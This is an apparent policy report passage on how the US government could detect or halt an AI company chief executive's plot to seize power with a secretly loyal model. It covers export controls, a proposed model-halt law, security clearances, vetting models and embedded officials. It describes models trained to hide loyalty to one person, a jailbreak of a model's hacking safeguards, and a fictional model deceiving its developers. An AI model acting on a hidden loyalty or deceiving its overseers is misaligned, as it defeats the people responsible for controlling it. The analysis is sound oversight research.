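If the government discovered a plot, it could use several powers against the company, the mildest of which is to stop buying from it. Federal contracts let an agency end a purchase for its own convenience, without proving that the company did anything wrong, and the agency can stop using a model the same day. The company can take a dispute to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, which may award it money for work already done but will not normally make the agency keep buying.

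In the example, ending the contract would protect the defense agency but leave the company with all its copies of the model. The Pentagon tried a harsher measure against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, but a court struck down the designation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

The next step up is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. An order to freeze property or block transactions can take effect as soon as the president signs it, and the company's remedy is to sue in federal court.

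Judges have held presidents to the Act's limits. In 2020 they blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the Act exempts the exchange of information, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorize tariffs. An AI company may well have foreign investors, which would satisfy the Act's requirement of a foreign interest. But the threat would still come from an American working in the United States, and a court would probably take that into account.

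The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign connection. It lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of their other business when this is necessary or appropriate for the national defense. A company usually has days or weeks to accept an order or give a permitted reason for refusing it, and it can appeal within the government before going to court. But Congress designed the Act to get things made, so this power is of little use to a government that wants to stop a training run.

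A less familiar part of the Act is more promising for oversight. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to administer the Act or study the defense industry. President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety testing. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

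This is probably the closest existing law comes to a right to see how a company uses AI internally, because it requires neither a foreign threat nor a suspected crime. Using it can also be faster than passing new legislation. But a company could challenge a demand as unrelated to defense production, and the penalties for refusing are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years.

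### The export-control letter of June 12, 2026

Export controls are the only power the US government has used to shut down a frontier model. The Commerce Department can require a license before anyone sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can impose the requirement on one company through a private "is-informed" letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

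On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. The other, Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organizations that defend software. Government officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had also approved its release.

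Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those in the United States.

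Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer that evening. Its other models stayed available.

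Anthropic obeyed the directive but disputed its grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit. The government never published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders had to judge the dispute mainly from Anthropic's account.

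The restrictions ended in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days, and the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day.

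No court had to approve any of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review agency actions, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but once the government lifted the controls, a judge had little left to block.

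The legal objections were serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The rule on military intelligence that Lutnick cited covers particular countries, but he applied it to all foreign nationals worldwide.

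Other agencies had little chance to object either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that letters of this kind do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application does. He said Commerce had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow Executive Order 14409's voluntary process for sharing models before release. RUSI, a British defense think tank, drew a similar lesson from the affair in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, observing that the government can compel companies to provide what it has asked them to offer voluntarily.

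The June letter shows that the government can halt the use of a leading model within hours and keep it offline for weeks, even when its legal authority is shaky and the company disagrees. Few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that authority.

But the same letter could make matters worse if it were used against the invented chief executive. It would cut off customers and foreign employees but still allow Americans inside the company, including the chief executive, to use the model. The foreign researchers who lost access might include the people most likely to notice something wrong. Officials also acted in June because outsiders had found a flaw in a product that anyone could buy, and outsiders would have no product to examine if a plot ran on an unreleased model.

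### Search and arrest

Search and arrest are the government's strongest ordinary powers, and they best fit an insider plot because they apply directly to the chief executive and the computers. FBI agents need probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime or that a place contains evidence of one. A judge can issue a warrant within hours, and agents could then seize the confidential project's training data, logs and machines, which would stop it at once.

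A criminal case also gives the suspect the strongest safeguards. An arrested person must normally see a judge within a day or two. Defense lawyers can later ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, and the company can ask for its property back. These protections are one reason to prefer an arrest to a private letter, but they also prevent agents from acting on a vague suspicion. Rebellion and seditious conspiracy are hard to prove before anyone uses force, so the FBI might have to arrest people for fraud or false statements to the government instead.

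Arresting the chief executive might not end the danger either. A copy of the loyal model could keep running in a rented data center under instructions given weeks earlier, and agents might not know the copy existed. They would need the company's engineers or NSA experts to find every copy and shut it down.

If a plot turned into open violence, the Insurrection Act would let the president send troops, whom federal law otherwise mostly keeps out of police work. Courts have traditionally deferred to the president's judgment that troops are needed. Decisions to arrest are also subject to political control, because the president can fire both the attorney general and the FBI director. An AI company's chief executive who had the president's support would have much less to fear from the FBI.

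### A proposed power to block a model

None of these powers lets the government stop a model simply because it is dangerous, but Congress has begun to consider one that would. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic circulated a third proposal confidentially among congressional offices until Politico published the draft on October 16.

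Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and show a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an order could halt a model for 45 days.

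The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim saw the draft as the work of a company that the government had harmed and that wanted protection, which was a reasonable thing to want after the June letter.

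Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the approach, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI disasters cannot be undone, so the government should be able to take a model offline first and argue in court afterwards. A law could combine the two positions by allowing an immediate halt that expires unless a judge confirms it within a few days. That would keep the speed of the June letter and add the court hearing it lacked.

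The draft's effect on the government's existing powers is less clear. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said that it does not replace export controls or other national security authorities. If Stanciuc's reading is right, Congress would replace the only power that has stopped a model with a slower one.

The first difficulty in the invented company's case is that it may not fit any of the listed causes. The chief executive's model is not a biological weapon and has carried out no cyberattack. It has not obviously escaped its developer's control either, since it does exactly what the chief executive wants. The department's best argument would be that the developer is the whole company, so a model secretly serving one officer has escaped the control of the board and shareholders. A judge might accept this, but the drafters were almost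 certainly thinking of a model that escapes everyone's control. Quartz (2026) reports that the wider framework Anthropic published in June added AI-accelerated AI development to its list of catastrophic risks. That list did not include a person using AI to seize power either.

Imminence would be even harder to show. During the four months of internal use, the worst harm may be years away. On the day of a power grab, the danger would be imminent, but it would be too late to petition a court.

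The scale of the harm would also be uncertain. Losing democratic government is a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but a quiet takeover might kill nobody, and the department would struggle to put a dollar figure on it in advance. The company's lawyers, by contrast, could give exact figures for the revenue lost to a halt, and could call the defense agency as a user that depended on the model.

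A court order against a model does not entitle anyone to search the company. Even a 45-day order would be useful if it gave investigators time to read the training data, but the chief executive could use that time to delete the records or prepare a successor model.

The draft would work better against a plot whose next step was a cyberattack. If an employee gave the Commerce Department transcripts showing the chief executive's agents preparing to shut down a city's power grid the following week, the cause would be on the list, the danger would be imminent, and the damage could easily exceed $1 billion. But the same transcripts would likely give the FBI probable cause to arrest the chief executive that day, without waiting for a ruling on the model.

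## Vetting company leaders and staff through security clearances

Searches, arrests and court orders depend on someone already suspecting a plot. Security clearances come earlier, because officials investigate people before trusting them and keep checking afterwards. The US government grants clearances for access to classified information. No federal rule appears to require one for access to a powerful AI model, so clearance vetting applies to an AI company only to the extent that the company does classified work for the government.

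### Clearing the company

Under *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government office that wants to buy from the company, or a contractor that already has a clearance, has to sponsor it and show that it needs classified information for the work.

A chief executive who did not want officials looking into the company could therefore turn down classified contracts. The company would lose sales, since AI models already run on the defense department's classified networks (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). A developer might keep those sales and still avoid vetting by letting a cleared cloud provider run its model on those networks.

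Once a company has a sponsor, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that it is an American company located in the United States, has a record of honest dealing and is not under too much foreign influence. DCSA doesn't publish how long this takes. Jones's guide for employers, *Getting a Facility Clearance*, reports that the agency handles 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. DCSA has set a target of 14 days for 90 percent of cases.

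People with clearances must fill three roles at the company: a senior manager who is accountable for the site, a facility security officer, and an official who runs the insider-threat program. One person may hold more than one role. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the senior manager appoints the other two. The insider-threat official gathers and reports information that a colleague may be a danger. In the hypothetical company, the chief executive would probably be the senior manager, and would then choose the person who should report the chief executive if the chief executive became a danger. The senior manager also certifies to the agency every year that management fully supports the security program.

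The company must also list anyone else who holds a majority of its stock or can influence its management, directly or indirectly. That should cover controlling founders and perhaps trustees like Anthropic's, so an overseer could use the list to see who actually controls the company. The agency then either requires each of these people to get a clearance or lets the company formally exclude them from classified information.

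To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution, using wording from the rule, that the person won't have access to classified information and cannot adversely affect how the company carries out its classified contracts. A board could hardly affirm this truthfully about someone who can secretly change the model the company sells to the defense agency. But the wording concerns "policies or practices" on classified contracts, and a company's lawyers could argue that this doesn't cover ordinary commercial training.

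A company can also put its secret work in a subsidiary. The agency then decides separately whether the parent needs a clearance too. If not, the subsidiary's manager goes through vetting, but the chief executive of the whole group may never do so. This is sensible for an ordinary defense contractor, because the parent's leaders never see the secrets, but it makes much less sense when the parent trains the model.

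### Clearing the person

An applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign travel, jobs, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against official records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An official called an adjudicator then weighs the results and decides whether to grant the clearance.

Getting a clearance is slow. According to the latest averages from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, a defense contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. In the invented company, the confidential project lasts ten weeks and the internal use another four months, or about 190 days in all. A chief executive who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day the project began would,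 with average processing time, still be waiting when the defense agency bought the model.

Clearance processing has become faster across the government but still misses its targets. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that clearances for the most sensitive positions take just under 150 days, against a goal of 75, and that figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases. Older figures are even less reliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete, and that much of the data reported from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

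Most people can start work before their vetting is finished, so waiting times matter less than they seem to. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers begin after a quick preliminary check, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is also using AI to speed up background checks. If DCSA used a frontier company's model to vet that company's leaders, a secretly loyal model could help clear the person it was loyal to.

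Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. Only US citizens can get an ordinary clearance, although the government occasionally gives a foreign national limited access. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, warns that the citizenship requirement excludes a significant share of AI experts in the United States. It adds that rules on past drug use may disqualify or put off others, especially in Silicon Valley.

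The leading AI companies don't appear to publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals or hold clearances. The nearest public figure is an estimate by MacroPolo, a think tank, that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Some of them have since become citizens, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many are foreign nationals.

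A rule that only cleared people may work on the most capable models could remove a large part of a research team, as the June 2026 export-control letter briefly did at Anthropic. The rule might make theft by a foreign state less likely, but a chief executive who wanted exclusive access to the models might welcome it.

### What adjudicators look for

Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines from *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence that took effect in 2017. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the misuse of computers. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes a "whole-person concept", in which adjudicators weigh all reliable information about someone's life, good and bad, to make a single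 judgment about whether the person is an acceptable risk.

Most of the list concerns weaknesses that a foreign spy service could exploit, such as large debts that might tempt someone to sell secrets or a hidden affair that might expose them to blackmail. A chief executive who wants political power may have no debts, no foreign friends and an excellent record. They may also answer the questionnaire honestly without revealing that ambition, because none of the questions cover it.

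The guideline on allegiance comes closest to covering an insider power grab. It counts support for sedition against an applicant, along with any association with people who use illegal or unconstitutional means to overthrow or influence the government. A quiet takeover using an AI model loyal to the insiders would fit that description even if nobody used force. But the directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only warning signs. An adjudicator could refuse a clearance to a known plotter but has no special way to discover one.

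Wanting power is not a warning sign under the clearance guidelines, and it probably shouldn't be. Building a large company takes ambition, and many executives lobby officials, donate to campaigns or think about running for office. If officials could deny a clearance because someone seemed too ambitious, they could deny one to almost any founder they disliked.

Even foreign spying, which the system was built to catch, can go unnoticed for years. Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years while he worked at the FBI, and Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both held clearances throughout. But these are only the failures, and nobody can count the people whom vetting deterred or turned away.

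### After the clearance

Until recently, officials reinvestigated cleared people every several years. DCSA retired those reviews in June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert a reviewer when something changes. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, ClearanceJobs reports. In one recent quarter, the number of open investigations into alerts rose from about 9,000 to 27,000, and the Performance Accountability Council rated the government's overall progress in managing personnel risk as "poor".

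Continuous vetting would alert officials if the chief executive were arrested or went bankrupt, but not if a project used 2 percent of the company's computers, because it does not search the company's logs. NSPM-11, the June 2026 directive, offers companies help with vetting their staff, but that offer does not give officials a right to see the logs.

The reporting duties may be more useful. Under eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, a cleared company must tell DCSA about changes in its ownership or key managers, suspicious contacts, and adverse information about cleared staff. It must also promptly write to the FBI about any actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or "subversive activities" at any of its sites. This last duty also covers unclassified work and people without clearances. It is probably the only existing rule that would require the hypothetical company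 to report its own chief executive's project.

The duty to report falls on the company, which the chief executive runs. Still, it gives a nervous security officer a good reason to call the FBI, and makes it harder for a manager to call that disloyal. Employees can also use a government hotline without going through the company. DCSA can require a company to arrange private interviews with staff and hand over the personnel records of someone under investigation.

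Enforcement is rare. Jones reports that in fiscal 2025 the agency invalidated 24 facility clearances and revoked none. Invalidation bars a company from new classified contracts. The agency reviewed only about half of the facilities due for an annual review. It gave more than 99 percent of the companies it rated a satisfactory rating or better, which could mean that contractors are careful or that reviewers are lenient.

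### How many innocent people would fail

Vetting also produces false alarms that better investigators cannot eliminate, because when very few people in a group are guilty, even a fairly accurate test flags mostly innocent people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this clearly in its review of the evidence on lie detectors, which some agencies use alongside background checks.

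The council imagined giving 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence gave it reason to expect. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,598 innocent people, or 16 percent, also fail. Only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If examiners make the test harder to fail, so that only 39 innocent people do, they catch only 2 of the spies.

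The same error rates can be applied to the 60 people at the invented company who can change the training process, assuming that exactly one of them is plotting.

| Group | Setting of the test | Innocent people who fail | Guilty people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Sensitive | 1,598 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Strict | 39 | 2 | 5% |
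| 60 posts, 1 plotter | Sensitive | 9.4 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 60 posts, 1 plotter | Strict | 0.2 | 0.2 | 46% |

The small group makes the problem more manageable. A good counterintelligence team could look closely at the ten or so people who fail on the sensitive setting, or skip the test and look closely at all 60. On the strict setting, a failure would be strong evidence, but about 64 percent of the time nobody would fail, and the company might take that as proof that it had no problem.

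The calculation favors screening because it assumes there is a plotter. At the council's rate of one in a thousand, only about one company in 17 would have a plotter among its 60 people. At each of the other 16, screening would only cast suspicion on about ten innocent people who are hard to replace. Background checks may have quite different error rates from polygraphs, but nobody has measured those rates for plotters of this kind.

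Polygraphs would probably work less well against an insider power grab than against spying. Security polygraphs ask mainly about spying and leaks, and a chief executive with no foreign contacts could truthfully deny both. The National Research Council found polygraphs more useful for questions about a specific incident than for general screening. If a log showed an unexplained change to the training data, an investigator could ask a suspect whether they had ordered it, which is a much better question than whether they are loyal. Even then, the result would be a reason to investigate further rather than proof.

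The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) recounts how Congress told the department to revise its polygraph program in light of the council's report. The department then began to use the test more selectively.

### Clearances as a weapon against dissenters

An official who can judge a person's trustworthiness in secret can also punish that person for disagreeing. The best-known case is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He later advised the government against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, and a board held a closed hearing on the case the following spring.

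The government's case relied on Oppenheimer's past association with Communists and his admitted lies to security officers. But the charges also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the bomb, testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on what he told his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the commission agreed by four to one. Its majority wrote that his views on the bomb had played no part in the decision. In 2022 the Energy Department canceled the ruling because the process had been unfair.

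Courts offer limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a laborer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not reconsider the Navy's reasons. The Court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that officials with the relevant expertise have to make it. Lower courts have since mostly refused to second-guess such decisions, though some will hear claims that the government violated the Constitution. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from canceling the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

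The government has good reasons for wanting little court review of its decisions to refuse or revoke security clearances. Explaining a refusal in open court could expose an informant, and a judge who wrongly restored a spy's access could do lasting harm. But limited review also makes it hard to tell a real security decision from a political one.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, who had led CISA during Trump's first term. Trump had fired him in 2020 after he said that year's election was secure. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress conservative opinions and of falsely denying that the election had been rigged. Courts and state officials had found no fraud that could have changed the result.

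The order also told agencies to suspend clearances at organizations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked, while they reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest. The government never had to show that his colleagues had done anything wrong. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned a week after the order, saying he wanted to fight the accusations without involving the company.

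An AI company that depended on clearances would be far more exposed. If all 60 people who can train its model needed one, a president could stop the work by suspending their clearances, or threaten to do so until the company dismissed someone. People who speak up would be most at risk, including a researcher who reported that officials and the chief executive were plotting together.

A chief executive could misuse the system too. The chief executive appoints the insider-threat official, who must report adverse information about cleared staff, and the company is generally safe from defamation suits over required reports. The rules forbid reports based on rumor, but an engineer who had just asked awkward questions about a confidential project would struggle to show why the company had suddenly started looking into their finances.

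### The Nvidia case

In November 2026, a company leader briefly lost his job over a counterintelligence concern. Nvidia is not a frontier AI company, but it makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and all the frontier companies depend on it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left on November 12 after press reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang admitted to an affair without saying with whom. The businesswoman's Singapore-based company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, some of which probably reached China, according to Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*.

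The chair of Nvidia's board had said that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but days later, on November 23, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The company said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. It described him as the target of a foreign intelligence effort.

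President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump said afterwards that the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct and no security risk. He also asked Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of whether it had followed export controls. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump had dialed into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Nvidia did not name the officials who had reassured it, and federal authorities were still investigating the alleged intelligence operation.

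The officials may well have been right about Huang, since they had information the public does not. But the way they reached the board is a poor model for judging a company's leader. Nobody published the evidence or the standard they applied, and the president, who commands the investigators, was openly campaigning for one result. An executive the president disliked might have met the opposite outcome, with just as little explanation.

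The case also shows that even a very powerful founder can be removed within days over counterintelligence concerns, at least when those concerns become public. But the concerns here rested on an alleged foreign connection, and the press and the board would not have the same reason to act against an ambitious chief executive without one.

### Vetting the model as an insider

The government now trusts AI models, as well as people, with secrets. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that AI models in defense and intelligence agencies meet the usual definition of an insider, because they have authorized access and could use it to do harm. They report that the defense department's GenAI.mil platform has passed 1.3 million users. Most insider-threat policies were written for "a person" or "personnel", so they might not cover a model that leaked information or sabotaged its work.

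Pistillo and colleagues propose adapting personnel vetting to AI models. Agencies would test a model in realistic situations before giving it access, monitor it continuously, and define in advance which behaviors would disqualify it. An agency could then suspend a model's access if it misbehaved and formally review the case, much as it does with a cleared employee.

Their main concern is a model that pursues goals nobody intended, but the same procedure would apply to one that secretly serves its maker. In some ways a model is easier to vet than a person. Investigators cannot review everything a job applicant has ever learned, but they could search a model's training data and put the same model through 12,000 test conversations, none of which it would remember. A model's clearance would have to end whenever the company changed its weights, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal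 any change.

The tests would still miss a carefully hidden loyalty in the model unless the company supplied the training data, and the purchase contract is the natural place to require that data. Monitoring the model inside the agency would begin only after the sale and would not cover the company's own copies.

### How clearances score

Vetting would cover more of the danger if the government required it for access to capable models, whether or not people handle secrets. Arnold would extend vetting this way by treating the riskiest models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. In other fields, the government already requires vetting without making all the work secret. The FBI checks everyone who works with the most dangerous germs and toxins, although much of that research is unclassified, and operators of nuclear power plants must investigate workers before letting them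 into sensitive areas unescorted.

A similar rule for AI could cover the 60 people who can change the training process and the 12 who can use a model without safeguards. It would need to forbid exemptions for the chief executive and give anyone who failed vetting an independent appeal. The scores in the table cover only the present system.

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the top leaders | Partly | The senior manager of a cleared company needs a clearance, but a parent company's chief executive may not. |
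| Has sources the company does not control | Partly | Investigators use public records and interview acquaintances, but have no independent view of the company's computers. |
| Can detect a hidden loyalty | No | Investigators examine people, and nothing in the process tests a model. |
| Sees internal use | No | The rules protect classified information, and a company can train and use a model without any. |
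| Can act in time | Rarely | Officials can suspend a clearance quickly, but this does not stop a training run on commercial computers. |
| Cannot use the capability itself | Yes | Investigators never need access to the model, though a president can use clearances to put pressure on the people who have it. |

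## Placing officials inside AI companies

An official working inside an AI company could see what its computers are doing. Investigators who vet its executives for security clearances learn about debts, arrests and foreign contacts, but they never see this. Most people who have proposed placing officials inside AI companies wanted to protect American companies from Chinese spies, though two of the best-known proposals also express fear of the companies' own leaders.

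### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of close government involvement with his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, while their companies worked for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He thought a chief executive who controlled superintelligence could quite plausibly overthrow the US government, and he trusted the state's chain of command more than any company's management. Officials would run his proposed project rather than monitor it, which might only move the danger of a power grab into government.

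Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks, proposed a more limited role for officials. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run a superintelligence project day to day. They would therefore confine officials to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI, and the integrity of the chain of command.

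The most useful advice from Harris and Harris is that overseers should talk to the companies' researchers directly and constantly, with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. They report that some AI companies use their policy teams as a "smokescreen" that filters what the government hears. Some officials knew that they were not getting the full picture but could not reach the technical staff, and many researchers wanted to share concerns but their employers did not let them. Harris and Harris's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how common the filtering is, but they heard the complaint from dozens of people in both government and the companies, which makes it more believable.

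In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal a model from a fictional company called OpenBrain. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, mainly to prevent another theft. Months later, the company's own researchers find evidence that a newer model is deceiving them, and the public learns of it when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the press. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, who vote on whether to keep using the model. In one ending, they vote six to four to continue, with disastrous results.

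*AI 2027* is fiction, so it is not evidence that embedded officials would miss such a problem. But it was meant to be realistic, and it describes a plausible division of labor, in which the security staff guard against thieves and the committee learns about the model from the people who built it.

No agency appears to have announced a standing post inside a frontier AI company. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design oversight of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary process for sharing models. The closest thing to a posting so far may be the few weeks of meetings officials held with Anthropic's technical staff after that month's export-control letter.

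### What the job would involve

The proposals leave out most of the practical details, and these largely determine whether an embedded official could expose a plot by a chief executive.

The official would first need a legal right to work inside the company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that companies now decide what outsiders may examine, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. An official on those terms would depend on the company's permission. A law or a contract would have to let the official enter any office or data center without notice, and bar the company from ending the posting on its own.

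The official would need read-only access to the company's records. The most important are the computing schedule, the history of the training data, the list of people who can use a model without safeguards, and any record of someone switching off monitoring. The official would also attend the meetings where managers approve large training runs and could speak to any employee in private.

The official should report to someone outside the company and outside any agency that wants to buy its models, because a buyer has a reason to overlook problems. The official could report to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog whom federal law protects from some kinds of interference, and send copies of the reports to the intelligence committees of Congress. A posting of two or three years would give an official time to learn how the company works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its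 resident inspectors stay at one American nuclear power plant for up to seven years, but AI officials might become too friendly with company staff in that time.

In the invented company, the official would see the confidential project on the computing schedule in its first week. The project's use of 2 percent of the computers would not look strange, but the official might notice that it had no human researchers, since the chief executive had given the work to AI agents. The official could then read a random sample of the conversations that the agents were adding to the training data. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that 100 conversations would be enough to raise suspicion if one in eight openly favored the chief executive.

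The chief executive could say the data was for safety research. Safety researchers deliberately build disloyal models to learn how to detect them, as Lamerton and Roger did, and the training data for those models would look much the same. The official could test that explanation by asking whether the data was going into a small experimental model or the company's next product. An official who could not trace the data to a particular training run would have to rely on the chief executive's word.

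### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried something close to this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. BT, the country's largest telecoms company, chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005, and officials worried that China might use the equipment to spy on British networks or disrupt them. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff examined Huawei's products for weaknesses and told the government and British telecoms companies what they found.

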